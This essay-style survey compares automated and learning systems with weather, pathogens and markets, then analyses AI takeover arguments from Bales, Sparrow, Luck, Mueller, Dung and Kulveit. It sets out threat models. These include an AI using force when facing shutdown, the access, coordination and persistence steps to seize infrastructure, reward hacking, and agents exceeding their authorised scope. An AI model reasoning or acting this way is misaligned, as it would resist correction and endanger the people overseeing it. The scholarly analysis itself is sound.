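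Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, links the traffic light to a 1961 lecture in which Hart said that people interpret each other's movements as signs of intention and choice, rather than seeing one another merely as moving bodies. A driver who sees another car run a red light can therefore resent it as a breach of a rule both drivers share. A cloud has no intentions, so resenting one would be like beating a table, as the spoilt child in *Emile* does.

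A collision alarm is like the red light, because aviation rules require pilots to follow it. A route map is more like the clouds, because a driver uses it as evidence about the roads and breaks no rule by ignoring it. The same device can work in both ways, since Hart accepts that some people reject a society's rules and pay attention to them only to avoid punishment. A driver who stops only at junctions with cameras treats a red light as a sign that she might be fined, much as people treat clouds as a sign of rain.

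Hart's distinction separates traffic signals from the weather, but it doesn't mean that the signals have power of their own. Their authority comes from the traffic rules, and a legal system has what Hart calls *rules of change*, which let people introduce and repeal rules. If a legislature repealed the rule about red lights, the lights could keep changing, but drivers would no longer have that reason to stop.

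### Human origin and sensitivity

In the Yale Law Journal, Hershovitz asks how a speed-limit sign can affect what drivers ought to do. Part of his answer is that the sign's text and location normally reflect decisions by people who know about traffic, so drivers can learn from it how fast they can safely go. Because people set the limit, drivers can also ask them why they chose 35 miles per hour and campaign to change it. A thunderstorm's route is not the result of a decision, so nobody can give reasons for choosing it.

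Something doesn't gain power over people just because humans caused it, though. Greenhouse gas emissions have made heatwaves hotter and more frequent, which gives people a complaint against the emitters, but a heatwave made worse by emissions has no more power over anyone than a natural one.

Sensitivity to people's behaviour is another possible difference, but it doesn't hold in every case. If enough drivers avoid a traffic jam shown on a map, the jam may never form, whereas rain falls even if everyone who reads the forecast stays at home. But a fixed-time traffic signal, like the tide, doesn't respond to what people do, and some natural dangers are highly sensitive to people, such as an avalanche that a skier's weight can set off.

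Sensitivity can also give people control over a machine. For example, a pedestrian can press a button to make a signal stop traffic. A sensitive system can help people or work against them, depending on whether its response brings about or counteracts what they were trying to do.

### Reaching a target despite resistance

In 1890 the American psychologist William James described the relevant kind of response, in which something changes its path to reach a fixed destination. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way round. Iron filings moving towards a magnet follow a fixed path, so if a card blocks their way they stay pressed against it.

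A storm is like the filings in this respect. When a town builds a sea wall, the storm does not turn towards the unprotected end. A thermostat does compensate for what people do, and the effect is easy to calculate. A house loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between the indoor temperature T and the outdoor temperature T₀. If k is the rate of loss per degree, keeping the house at T requires heating power of

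H = k(T − T₀)

Suppose it is 5°C outside and k is 0.2 kilowatts per degree. Keeping the house at 20°C takes 3 kilowatts. Someone then opens a window, which raises k to 0.3. A heater with a constant output of 3 kilowatts lets the temperature fall to 15°C. A thermostat controlling a 6-kilowatt boiler runs it 75 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and the house stays at 20°C.

The following measure, which none of these writers uses, shows how much of people's resistance a system cancels. Let D be the change that people's action would cause if the system did not respond, and d the change that it actually causes. Then

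R = 1 − d/D

The storm's R is 0, because it does nothing to offset the wall. The thermostat's R is 1 in this example, because it prevents all 5 degrees of cooling that opening the window would have caused. If the occupants open more windows and k rises to 0.5, the boiler runs constantly but the house still cools to 17°C. With the constant heater, it would have cooled to 11°C, so the thermostat has prevented 6 of the 9 degrees of cooling, and R is about 0.67.

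Rivers fail this test because water follows the local slope and gets around obstacles only if there is a way down. When a landslide blocks a valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and continues downhill. But the River Jordan ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, and its water will never flow over the surrounding hills to the ocean.

A thermostat can compensate only by running the boiler for longer, but a learning system may be able to change its method. Suppose a video app's program earns a higher score the longer people watch, and the average user watches for 60 minutes a day. Many users switch off notifications, and the average falls to 50. The program can also vary the emails it sends and the clip that plays next. It tries different combinations, keeps the ones that hold people's attention, and brings the average back to 59, which gives it an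 R of 0.9. Its engineers may not know which change raised the average.

The score depends on the kind of resistance. The thermostat compensates fully for an open window, but not at all if someone cuts its power supply. A high score also doesn't show who holds the power. A landlord's locked thermostat counteracts the tenants' open windows, but it is still the landlord's tool. A high score does show that something is steering towards a result, which a storm does not do.

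### Diseases that evolve around medicine

Bacteria and viruses are a harder case, because they can defeat people's defences without intending to. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, found that the share of its staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half by 1948.

No bacterium has to look for a way around the drug. Suppose that one in a million bacteria happens to be resistant, and that each round of treatment kills 90 per cent of the others but none of the resistant ones. Each round then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by ten. After n rounds the ratio is

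10ⁿ / 1,000,000

After six rounds half the survivors are resistant, and after eight about 99 per cent are. Someone who knew no biology might conclude that the bacteria had worked out how penicillin kills them.

Evolution has no goal, however. It favours whichever variants leave the most descendants, so if a milder strain spreads better, the disease becomes milder. It also can't plan ahead, so a resistant variant has to arise by chance, and each intermediate form has to survive. Smallpox never evolved a way around vaccination, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

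If pathogens hold no power over people, then getting around resistance is not enough to have power either. This matters for learning systems because some of them work rather like evolution. The video app's program varied what it did and kept what raised its score, without needing a model of why people had switched off their notifications. A system that can model its surroundings is closer to Romeo, because it can predict that a method will fail and choose another before trying it. It also has a more definite target than evolution, since its score rewards the same thing until someone changes it.

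Pathogens have no minds, but controlling them can take constant effort. A sea wall can last for decades with only repairs, but the World Health Organization reviews the composition of flu vaccines twice a year because the viruses keep changing. People who want to limit what a learning system does may likewise have to keep revising their limits, whether or not the system has intentions.

### Markets

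Markets fit neither of Rousseau's categories well. People make them, and prices result from people's choices, but in a competitive market nobody sets the price of wheat. A farmer has to accept the price, as she has to accept the weather. Karl Marx wrote in his notebooks of 1857–58 that modern individuals combine personal independence with "objective dependence". For example, no lord tells the farmer what to plant, but she will lose the farm if no one buys what she grows.

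In an interview with Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, William Clare Roberts reads Marx as arguing that capitalists depend on the market too. Everyone's livelihood depends on the decisions of many other people, which nobody can predict or control. In Marx's view, many radicals of his time missed this when they thought of capitalists as monopolists and of the government as their enforcer.

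Suppose a cotton mill pays each worker £60 a day to weave two yards of cloth an hour, and materials cost £1 a yard. In a 12-hour day a worker makes 24 yards, so each yard costs £3.50. The market price is £3.60. The owner would like to cut the day to ten hours without cutting pay, but each worker would then make only 20 yards, each yard would cost £4, and the mill would lose 40p on every yard. So he keeps the 12-hour day, although no one has ordered him to.

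The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on Roberts's reading, the market is also closed to challenge. A producer can compete by offering better or cheaper goods, but this only keeps the market going. People can still change the market's rules from outside. In 1847 the British Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. John Fielden, who steered the act through the House of Commons, was a leading cotton manufacturer. If every mill has to shorten its day, prices can rise to cover the cost, so a law makes possible a change that no single owner could afford to make alone.

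Followers of Pettit and Lovett, who think that only agents can dominate, reply that specific people hold the power in a market. Marx gives them some support in a passage quoted in Mau's *Capitalisms Mute Compulsion* (2023), which says that the "mute compulsion of economic relations" seals the domination of the capitalist over the worker. The compulsion is impersonal, but a capitalist still dominates the worker. Roberts likewise observes that an employer who can fire people at will can usually count on obedience, especially from workers with few other sources of income. The employer benefits because the market leaves the worker without alternatives.

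This reply works well for the worker. A law against unfair dismissal would reduce the employer's power over her while leaving the market in place, which suggests that the power was the employer's. The reply works less well for the mill owner who wants a shorter working day, because no rival or customer gives him orders. Pettit and Lovett's followers would have to say that nobody dominates him and that he merely faces difficult conditions, as a farmer does in a drought. But he can complain that Parliament could change those conditions for everyone and has not done so.

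Markets can also appear to get around resistance, although a market as a whole has no target. Roberts says that, for Marx, workers' struggles for higher wages and against overwork were the main reason capitalists introduced new technology. Each owner kept pursuing his own profit by another method. Marx even expected the same process to bring workers together in larger factories, give them political experience and eventually enable them to replace capitalism.

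A manager at a social media company may be in the mill owner's position. She might prefer a feed that held people's attention less, but fear that users and advertisers would move to a competitor. Unlike the rain, the feed's weights are someone's responsibility, because the company sets them. Still, if competition leaves the company little choice, a rule that binds every platform may achieve more than an appeal to one company.

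### Where the comparison with nature holds

| | Made by people? | Does it respond to what people do? | Does it reach a target despite resistance? | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storm** | No, though emissions affect the climate | Hardly | No | No one; people can only prepare |
| **Pathogen** | Usually not | Yes, by evolving | It has no target, but it may evolve around defences | Doctors and health authorities can limit it and occasionally eradicate it |
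| **Market** | Yes | Yes, through prices | It has no overall target, but traders may get around restrictions | Legislatures, by binding everyone at once |
| **Fixed-time signal** | Yes | No | No | The traffic authority |
| **Thermostat** | Yes | Only through the room temperature | Yes, within the boiler's capacity | Whoever controls the dial |
| **Learning system** | Yes | Yes | Often, sometimes by methods its designers did not foresee | Its owner, if the owner notices and can correct it |

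The comparison with nature holds best for people caught in an event that is already under way. When grid frequency falls to 49 Hz and a relay cuts power to a district, a household can't stop it any more than it can stop lightning, and a charged battery helps in both cases. The comparison also suits an unplanned traffic jam. It fails when there is time to act, because engineers can change a relay's setting before the next emergency but can't change how lightning works.

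The comparison fails in a more worrying way for learning systems, which can adapt when people try to protect themselves. Moving to higher ground protects someone from the next flood of the same height, but an app may respond to a user switching off its notifications by learning other ways to hold her attention. People can correct a learning system, unlike the weather, but usually the owner can do this and the person affected can't.

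Owners may also try to deny responsibility for what their systems do. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had travelled. When he asked for the discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

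## Does present automation make an AI takeover less alarming or more likely?

Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, but it could correct the chatbot or take it offline. In an AI takeover, people would lose that ability. Some people find existing automation reassuring, because decades of machine control have brought no disaster. Others find it alarming, because a hostile system could use the automated equipment already in place. A third group thinks talk of takeover makes no sense while people decide what machines do. The strength of these arguments depends partly on what people would lose in a takeover and what would have to be true for one to happen.

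### Three ways of losing power

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, asks what people would lose, and distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment.

**Domination** means being subject to another's illegitimate power, and not all power over people is illegitimate. In an example Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players, because they consent and the coach is trying to improve their skills and careers. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder can use it against the interests of the people subject to it.

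**Incapacitation** means losing the ability to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. A farmer may suffer this when a factory poisons her land, even if nobody has given her an order.

**Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world ruled by a human dictator would not qualify, however miserable, because a human would still be making those decisions.

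People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth and living well, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which people have no say. Nobody would have to go hungry or take orders, but humanity would have lost influence over nearly everything that happened. Disenfranchisement also makes extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives currently make many important decisions.

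Existing automation has contributed to some of these harms on a small scale. Robodebt left some Australians unable to live as they had before, and a company arguably dominates a driver if its platform can dismiss her at will. But none of the systems described so far has disenfranchised humanity, because ministers and companies could still change or end them.

### Why powerful machines need not rule people

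AI gaining power does not necessarily mean that people lose it. Bales shows that the argument that one party's gain is always another's loss confuses two kinds of power. Power over people always requires someone subject to it, but AI systems would have reason to seek the power to act, which several parties can gain at once. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to act by becoming rich, and her patients gain it too, because they have more years to pursue their own plans.

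Two other arguments support the same conclusion better. The first is that a system might seek power over people as a means to its goal, either because their work is useful or because they might otherwise switch it off or build a competitor. The second is that it might gain resources in a way that leaves people with less. Buying up farmland would do this because the supply is limited, whereas a new mining technique could increase the supply of metal for everyone. A system could also change the physical world for its own purposes and make it harder for people to live in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the extreme case in 2008, when he wrote that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since it could find another use for their atoms.

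### How far a goal reaches

How much people would lose depends heavily on what Bales calls the scope of a system's goals. In his example, a share-trading program has a narrowly scoped goal if it only has to advise, within the next minute, whether to make one particular trade, and a broadly scoped goal if it has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how.

The difference is easy to express with invented numbers. Let r be the resources that a system controls and V the degree to which it achieves its goal:

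- narrow goal: V = min(r, 100)
- broad goal: V = r

The system with the narrow goal gains nothing from taking more than 100 units, while the system with the broad goal gains as much from the 101st unit as from the first. If people use 1 per cent of everything, the broad system's score falls 1 per cent short of its maximum, so even minor human activity interferes with its goal. Such a system might make people work as hard as possible, prevent them from getting in its way, and direct civilisation's resources towards its goal. A system with a narrow goal would seldom have a reason to do any of this.

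Narrow goals don't fully protect against a takeover. Many systems with modest needs could together deprive people of what they need, and a group of systems might agree to seize control if that were easy. Bales sets these possibilities aside as too complex for his paper. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals at all.

Present systems mostly have narrow goals, but some are hard to classify. A video app that maximises viewing time has a goal without an upper limit, since another minute always raises its score. However, it can pursue that goal only by choosing clips and sending notifications. It would become more dangerous if engineers let it decide how to spend a budget, even if they didn't change its goal.

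### When ruling people would pay

A system with broad goals would still need a reason to rule people rather than ignore them. Ruling them would benefit it only if its abilities fell in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where it could overpower people but still needed their labour or faced a threat from their resistance. A weaker system could not rule people, while an extremely capable one could do their work better than they could and would face little threat from them.

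If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this range. But the range may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity would already be too capable to need to do so. It might also be temporary, so that a system could rule people for a while and then have no more reason to. Neither possibility would protect people if the system had a use for their land, since it could gain from taking resources even when the owners were neither useful nor dangerous.

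Even in the middle range, trade may be better than force. Nations often buy what they could try to conquer, because wars are expensive and the aggressor may lose. Bales makes this point in words, but a simple formula shows what it depends on. Let F be what a system gains by seizing power successfully, L what it loses if people defeat it, T what it would gain by trading, and p the chance that the seizure succeeds. Force has the higher expected value only if

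pF − (1 − p)L > T, or equivalently p > (T + L) / (F + L)

If F and L are both 100 and T is 60, the system needs a better than 80 per cent chance of success. People can raise that threshold by making trade more rewarding or failure worse for the system. They would also have their own AI systems to help them, and if there were several powerful systems, they could ally with some against others. But trade deters force only if the system expects to go on trading. If people were about to shut it down anyway, T and L would both be close to zero, and the system would have reason to use force even with a slim chance of success.

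Peaceful methods can disempower people too. Critics say rich countries have used the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to gain power over poorer ones, and they make similar complaints about China's Belt and Road Initiative. An AI system might gain power by lending, hiring and persuading. Bales points out that anyone who fears this has to explain how these methods would lead to serious disempowerment, because the argument that assumes an AI would use force doesn't apply here.

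Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for takeover, including that some systems will have broadly scoped goals, that people won't be able to control those goals well enough, and that force will work better than cooperation. People could lose power even if some of these claims are false, and they might keep it even if all of them are true. Existing automation bears most directly on the claim that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. People have already handed a lot of power to automated systems, but few of those systems have been goal-driven in the relevant sense. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

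### Power that nobody uses

Bales concentrates on AI systems that actively use their power. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if the systems never used it. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that having a kind owner would not stop people from being pets.

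His argument builds on Philip Pettit's view that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, so a slaveholder dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them. Pettit adds that the interference must be arbitrary, meaning that the agent doesn't have to take account of the other person's interests as that person sees them. An AI that could override people whenever it liked would therefore dominate them even if it always left them alone.

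Sparrow thinks people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it consulted them and acted only as they wished. A government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it has to justify what it does and they can stop it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, because writers on the subject define the danger partly by its ability to defeat such attempts. It would behave well only as long as it wanted to. Sparrow doubts that engineers could make it incapable of wanting anything else. If they did, they might also make permanent any misunderstanding it had of what people wanted.

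Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, because God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. Someone who wants God to exist has to reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck suggests rejecting the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible.

Luck compares two imaginary futures in which new technologies make humanity so decadent and fearful that it decides to destroy every civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. In one future, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests and so cannot prevent this. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while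 leaving a well-motivated agent able to stop them from doing something terrible. Parents already have comparable power over children, though Luck doesn't claim adults are like children in every respect.

Luck's example shows that avoiding domination need not outweigh everything else. The people in his second future may still be dominated, and he doesn't claim that the example shows otherwise. Readers of the example also know that the AI intervenes for the right reasons, whereas people subject to a real superintelligence would have to take that on trust. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

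Most infrastructure does better on Sparrow's test. A collision alarm can require a pilot to climb immediately, but regulators can rewrite the rules that give it authority. Social media passes less clearly. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same idea of freedom to advertising and social media algorithms and finds that they already threaten it, because the algorithms can influence people without their noticing and those people have little power over the algorithms.

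### The argument from a safe past

The reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. Machines already control human affairs.
2. No catastrophe has followed.
3. Therefore control by machines is tolerable, and people have little reason to fear an AI takeover.

This argument works only if "control" means the same thing throughout. Machines control human affairs today in the sense that people follow their outputs, depend on them, or let them settle individual cases. In a takeover, machines would pursue their own goals and achieve them even when people objected. Someone can be happy with a great deal of the first kind of control and still have good reason to fear the second. Living with the first kind also teaches people little about what the second would be like.

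The safe record of past automation comes from systems that lacked the two features that make takeover dangerous. A system that took over would have broad goals and would resist correction. A traffic signal, by contrast, serves a goal that engineers chose, and more money or territory would not help it meet that goal. When automated systems did go wrong, people could often correct them, as AWS's engineers did when they turned off the programs that managed its address records.

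Even if one ignores these differences, the absence of a catastrophe so far rules out a high annual risk but not one that people should worry about. Suppose that automation had carried a 1 per cent risk of global catastrophe every year for the past fifty years. The chance of getting through all fifty without one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Yet the same annual risk would add up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years.

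The claim that no catastrophe followed also overlooks smaller disasters such as Robodebt, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people without threatening civilisation. On Sparrow's view, life without catastrophe may still be intolerable, because people can be well fed and still be slaves.

A more modest argument survives these objections. A long safe record is a good reason to accept another thermostat or adaptive traffic signal, but it gives much less support to AI agents, which choose their own methods and may not stay within their instructions. OpenAI's own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), confirmed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. Anyone who relies on the safe record must therefore explain why experience with programs that stayed within their tasks should apply to agents that sometimes exceed theirs.

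### The argument from infrastructure that obeys software

The opposite argument treats automation as a foothold for a hostile AI:

1. Software already operates much of the world's infrastructure.
2. A hostile AI could gain control of that software more easily than it could replace the people who would otherwise operate the infrastructure by hand.
3. Therefore automation leaves a hostile AI with fewer steps to take.

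Present automation plausibly leaves an AI with fewer steps to a takeover than it would face without automation. If workers run a power station with hand-turned valves, a program can't control it unless it can persuade or employ them. But many steps may remain, since a hostile AI would still need to gain access to the right systems, coordinate them, and keep control when people tried to take them back.

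Gaining access to infrastructure is harder than the phrase "infrastructure obeys software" suggests, because each machine obeys particular software. A grid relay, for example, responds to the setting its owner entered. An outside system would need permission to change that setting, or a way to change it without permission. People can grant the permission themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* argues that the main risk of AI agents comes from people giving increasingly capable systems increasingly consequential permissions, not from machines developing intentions of their own. If so, companies can limit how much control an AI could gain by deciding carefully what each agent may do.

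Running something takes more *coordination* than damaging it. In the Iberian blackout, relays with different owners and settings cut off two countries within half a minute, though nobody had meant them to. It is therefore easy to imagine a hostile system causing a blackout. But to rule through the grid, it would have to keep power flowing to the places it favoured and withhold it from others, while thousands of separately owned plants and devices responded. A total blackout would also shut down its own computers once their backup power ran out.

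*Persistence* may be the hardest of the three. Crews restored Spain's transmission network overnight, and AWS's engineers repaired their address records within hours. A hostile system would have to keep control while people who knew something was wrong worked to take it back. It would also need repairs, fuel and spare parts for as long as it stayed in control. Dependence could help it, since people might hesitate to shut down a system that also ran their hospitals.

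It is tempting to multiply the chances of these steps together. With invented figures of 18 per cent each, the chance of all three is 0.18³, or about 0.6 per cent. If automation doubled the chance of access, the total would rise only to about 1.2 per cent. But multiplying in this way assumes that success at one step says nothing about success at the others, and a system clever enough to gain access would probably be better at the rest too. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the system is so capable that it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds at each only 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 18 per cent, but the chance of completing all three is

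0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 7.4 per cent

This is more than ten times the earlier figure. The number of remaining obstacles is therefore less reassuring than it looks if one very capable system could overcome all of them. The foothold argument also provides no evidence about whether a hostile AI will exist. It shows only that such an AI would have more systems it could use in an automated society.

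The agent incidents of 2026 strengthen the part of this argument about access, because they show that an agent can sometimes reach more than its permissions allow. They don't show that an agent could keep control of infrastructure if the owners knew about the intrusion and wanted it to end.

### The argument that people set the tasks

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, thinks that both sides look for power in the wrong place. Writing for the Internet Governance Project, he argues that people, not AI, decide what tasks AI performs. His case comes down to this:

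1. A machine has no values or purposes except those that people give it.
2. Only something with purposes of its own could take power from people.
3. Therefore people hold the power that machines appear to have, and "AI takeover" misdescribes it.

Searle based a similar conclusion on consciousness. Mueller thinks that only living things have preferences, because they act to preserve themselves and can reproduce. A machine depends on people for its energy, materials and code, and it has an on-off switch. He writes that if society should prepare for a competing form of life, it should watch biotechnology laboratories, since rats and viruses compete successfully with people without much intelligence.

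Mueller can accept much of what Dyson noticed. He distinguishes the control that a person or device uses to pursue its own purpose from the control that emerges when many people depend on one another. Languages, laws and prices coordinate people in the second way, without anyone directing the whole. Public policy is a third kind of control, through which people act together to change such arrangements. On this account, AI extends a centuries-old form of coordination, and people who dislike the results can change the rules. Even when an autonomous weapon selects its own target, people built it and defined what counts as a target, so they remain responsible for the deaths.

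Mueller also addresses the worry that machines pursue the wrong goals. In an example of his described by Georgia Tech, an AI playing a boat-racing video game found that it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He attributes this to a scoring mistake that programmers can correct, and compares it with companies finding ways to obey a regulation while defeating its purpose. He adds that to become all-powerful, an AI in a data centre would need robots, electricity and maintenance, which it could not supply without human help.

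The strongest reply is that people do set the score, but this doesn't give them control over what the machine does. The designers of the boat race wanted the AI to win, but it drove in circles. They could correct it because it had no reason or means to stop them. A more capable system might have the means, and it might also have a reason, because changing its goal would prevent it from achieving the one it had. The philosopher Dung makes this part of a larger case in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that by 2100 it will be practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that competition and failures of coordination will lead people to build it, and that aligning its goals with human ones appears to be a hard technical problem. He concludes that such an AI would try to disempower people, because doing so would serve many misaligned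 goals.

Mueller's comparison with regulated companies supports this reply more than it supports his own argument. Legislators can rewrite a rule that companies have learned to evade, but the companies may hire lobbyists and lawyers to stop them. Machines' dependence on people doesn't guarantee human control either. As Butler's remarks about livestock show, people depend on cattle and still rule them. An AI that needed technicians might be able to pay them.

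Dung's last step is open to doubt too. Bales gives several reasons why a system with a misaligned goal might not try to disempower people. For example, its goal might be narrow, or trade might serve that goal better. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. But the reply to Mueller requires only that a system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and prevent them from changing it, which is much less than Dung tries to prove.

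Mueller's argument is stronger on responsibility. People design, buy and deploy these systems, and they should not be able to blame a program as Air Canada tried to. But people can be responsible for a system they don't control. Knight Capital was responsible for its program's unintended trades because it had released the program and then failed to control it.

The 2026 incidents weaken the claim that people decide what tasks AI performs, if that claim means that AI does only what people have decided. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Mueller could answer that engineers had still set the goals badly and could set them better. That answer is fair as long as the engineers can find the fault and the system doesn't stop them from correcting it.

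### Creeping dependence and seizure

People could gradually hand everything over to automated systems for convenience, or an AI could seize control. People who worry about automation often conflate these two dangers, but either could happen without the other. A society might forget how to manage without its programs even if every one of them did exactly what its owner asked, and a hostile AI might attack a society that had kept all its manual skills.

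A contributor to *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, expects the gradual process to be enough by itself. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI about as versatile as people.) Most people would tolerate each small loss of control because AI brought large benefits, and the losses would compound. If people gave up 2 per cent of their remaining influence every year, they would have about half their original influence after 34 years, with no single year in which they clearly lost control. The contributor also expects AI systems to become legal persons eventually, after which people could not simply replace them.

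This is a forecast about what people will choose, and it doesn't require any AI to seek power. A commuter who can no longer find her way without a phone is evidence of dependence, not of an approaching seizure. The two dangers can reinforce each other, since an AI that sought power might encourage people to depend on it, but they require different precautions. Practising restarting the network by hand helps grid operators recover from a failure more quickly, but it doesn't correct a hostile system's goals. Giving every AI exactly the goals its engineers intended would remove the motive for a seizure, but people could still lose the skills they had stopped using.

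## Can people lose control without any machine seizing it?

People could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI system disobeyed its owner, sought power or conspired with others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *gradual disempowerment*. In their account, companies, officials and households replace people with cheaper or better AI, one task at a time, until the institutions people live under have little reason to serve them.

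The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have leverage because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, anyone who insists on using people will tend to lose to competitors who don't.
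4. As institutions come to need people less, that leverage shrinks, and the deliberate controls weaken too.
5. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
6. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies can use economic power to influence laws, for example, and then use the laws to gain more economic power.
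7. People may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case unable to feed themselves.

People's leverage is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, police officers and clerks would refuse to work for it if it stayed. If machines did those jobs, a defeated government would have less to fear from ignoring the result. Similarly, a boycott works only if its participants have money to withhold.

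### How a state could stop needing its taxpayers

Consider an imaginary state that raises 100 billion dollars a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Its finance ministry considers closing schools and clinics. This would save 5 billion a year but leave workers sicker and less skilled, so wages, and the taxes on them, would fall by a tenth. If s is the saving, w the revenue from wages and h the fraction of that revenue lost, the state gains

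G = s − hw

With w at 60 billion, G is 5 − 6 = −1 billion, so even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. Then companies replace most of their workers with AI. Revenue from wages falls to 10 billion, and taxes on AI profits make up the difference. Closing the schools would now gain the state 5 − 1 = 4 billion. Nobody voted for a new education policy, but closing the schools became profitable for the state once wage revenue fell below 50 billion.

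People's loss of influence over government can then weaken their influence elsewhere. The AI companies now supply most of the government's budget, so ministers worry more about the companies moving abroad than about teachers going on strike. Suppose the companies use that worry to get ministers to repeal a law that requires people to review certain decisions. More people then lose their jobs and households have less to spend, so shops and broadcasters gain less by pleasing them. The companies can also spend some of their profits on persuading the public that the change was good.

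A real government would have other reasons to keep schools open, including the wish to be re-elected. In the example it loses only its financial reason, but keeping schools open then depends more on elections.

Some states already get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares a state that lives on AI profits with these *rentier states*, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people, and that governments should therefore pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is rich and spends heavily on its citizens, but gives them little say in government. A state that doesn't need people's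 taxes may still provide for them without letting them control it. Norway also has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, but it was already a stable one when it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes wages.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion of Kulveit's group but doubts that taxes matter much to it. Many Americans pay no federal income tax but can still vote. Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary people have little influence even now, and have it mostly because they can strike, rebel or stop working. Even dictators have to keep their people alive and fit to work and fight. If he is right, a government could keep raising 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, perhaps by paying people to do unnecessary jobs, and still ignore those workers because a strike would not stop anything important.

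Pensioners are a problem for both versions. They do little paid work and seldom riot, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit's group could reply that pensioners have working children, and that workers expect to grow old themselves. That's reasonable, but it implies that votes and family ties can protect people the economy doesn't need, at least while it still needs most other people.

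### Losing control when nothing gains it

In the example of the state, the AI companies gained influence as citizens lost it. Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control without AI gaining any, since anything that stops people from reaching their goals reduces their control.

They mention research journals that receive floods of fake submissions. Suppose a journal's editors can check 300 papers a month and receive 250. AI tools then make it easy to produce plausible papers, and submissions rise to 1,000. The editors can now check only 30 per cent, so they must guess about the rest or leave them unread. They have lost control over the quality of what they publish. No program has taken over their job, and the people who send the fakes don't control the journal either, since they are competing with one another for space in it.

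Losses of this kind are much older than advanced AI. Chin and colleagues give the division of labour as an example. A worker who makes one part, or a company that supplies one component, can't control how the finished product turns out. Both may still be better off than if they had tried to make everything themselves.

How much such a loss matters depends on whose goal it affects and how important that goal is to them. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels. *Operational* goals concern routine actions, *tactical* goals serve a medium-term plan, and *strategic* goals set a long-term direction. Above these are *ideals*, which explain why someone has the other goals. The same event can belong to different levels for different people. Hiring a driver is operational for a delivery company, but taking the job may be strategic for the driver.

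Suppose a delivery company lets a program plan its drivers' rounds. Dispatchers used to do this every morning, and now nobody at the company can say why van 12 goes to the hospital before the school. The company has given up operational control. But if 97 per cent of parcels now arrive on time, up from 92 per cent, it has more control over whether it meets its main goal, and managers can still change that goal by telling the program to save fuel instead of time.

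One driver used to arrange her stops so that she could collect her son from school at four. The program doesn't take this into account, and she can't reorder the stops. The company regards the change as a routine decision, but it has put one of her most important goals out of reach.

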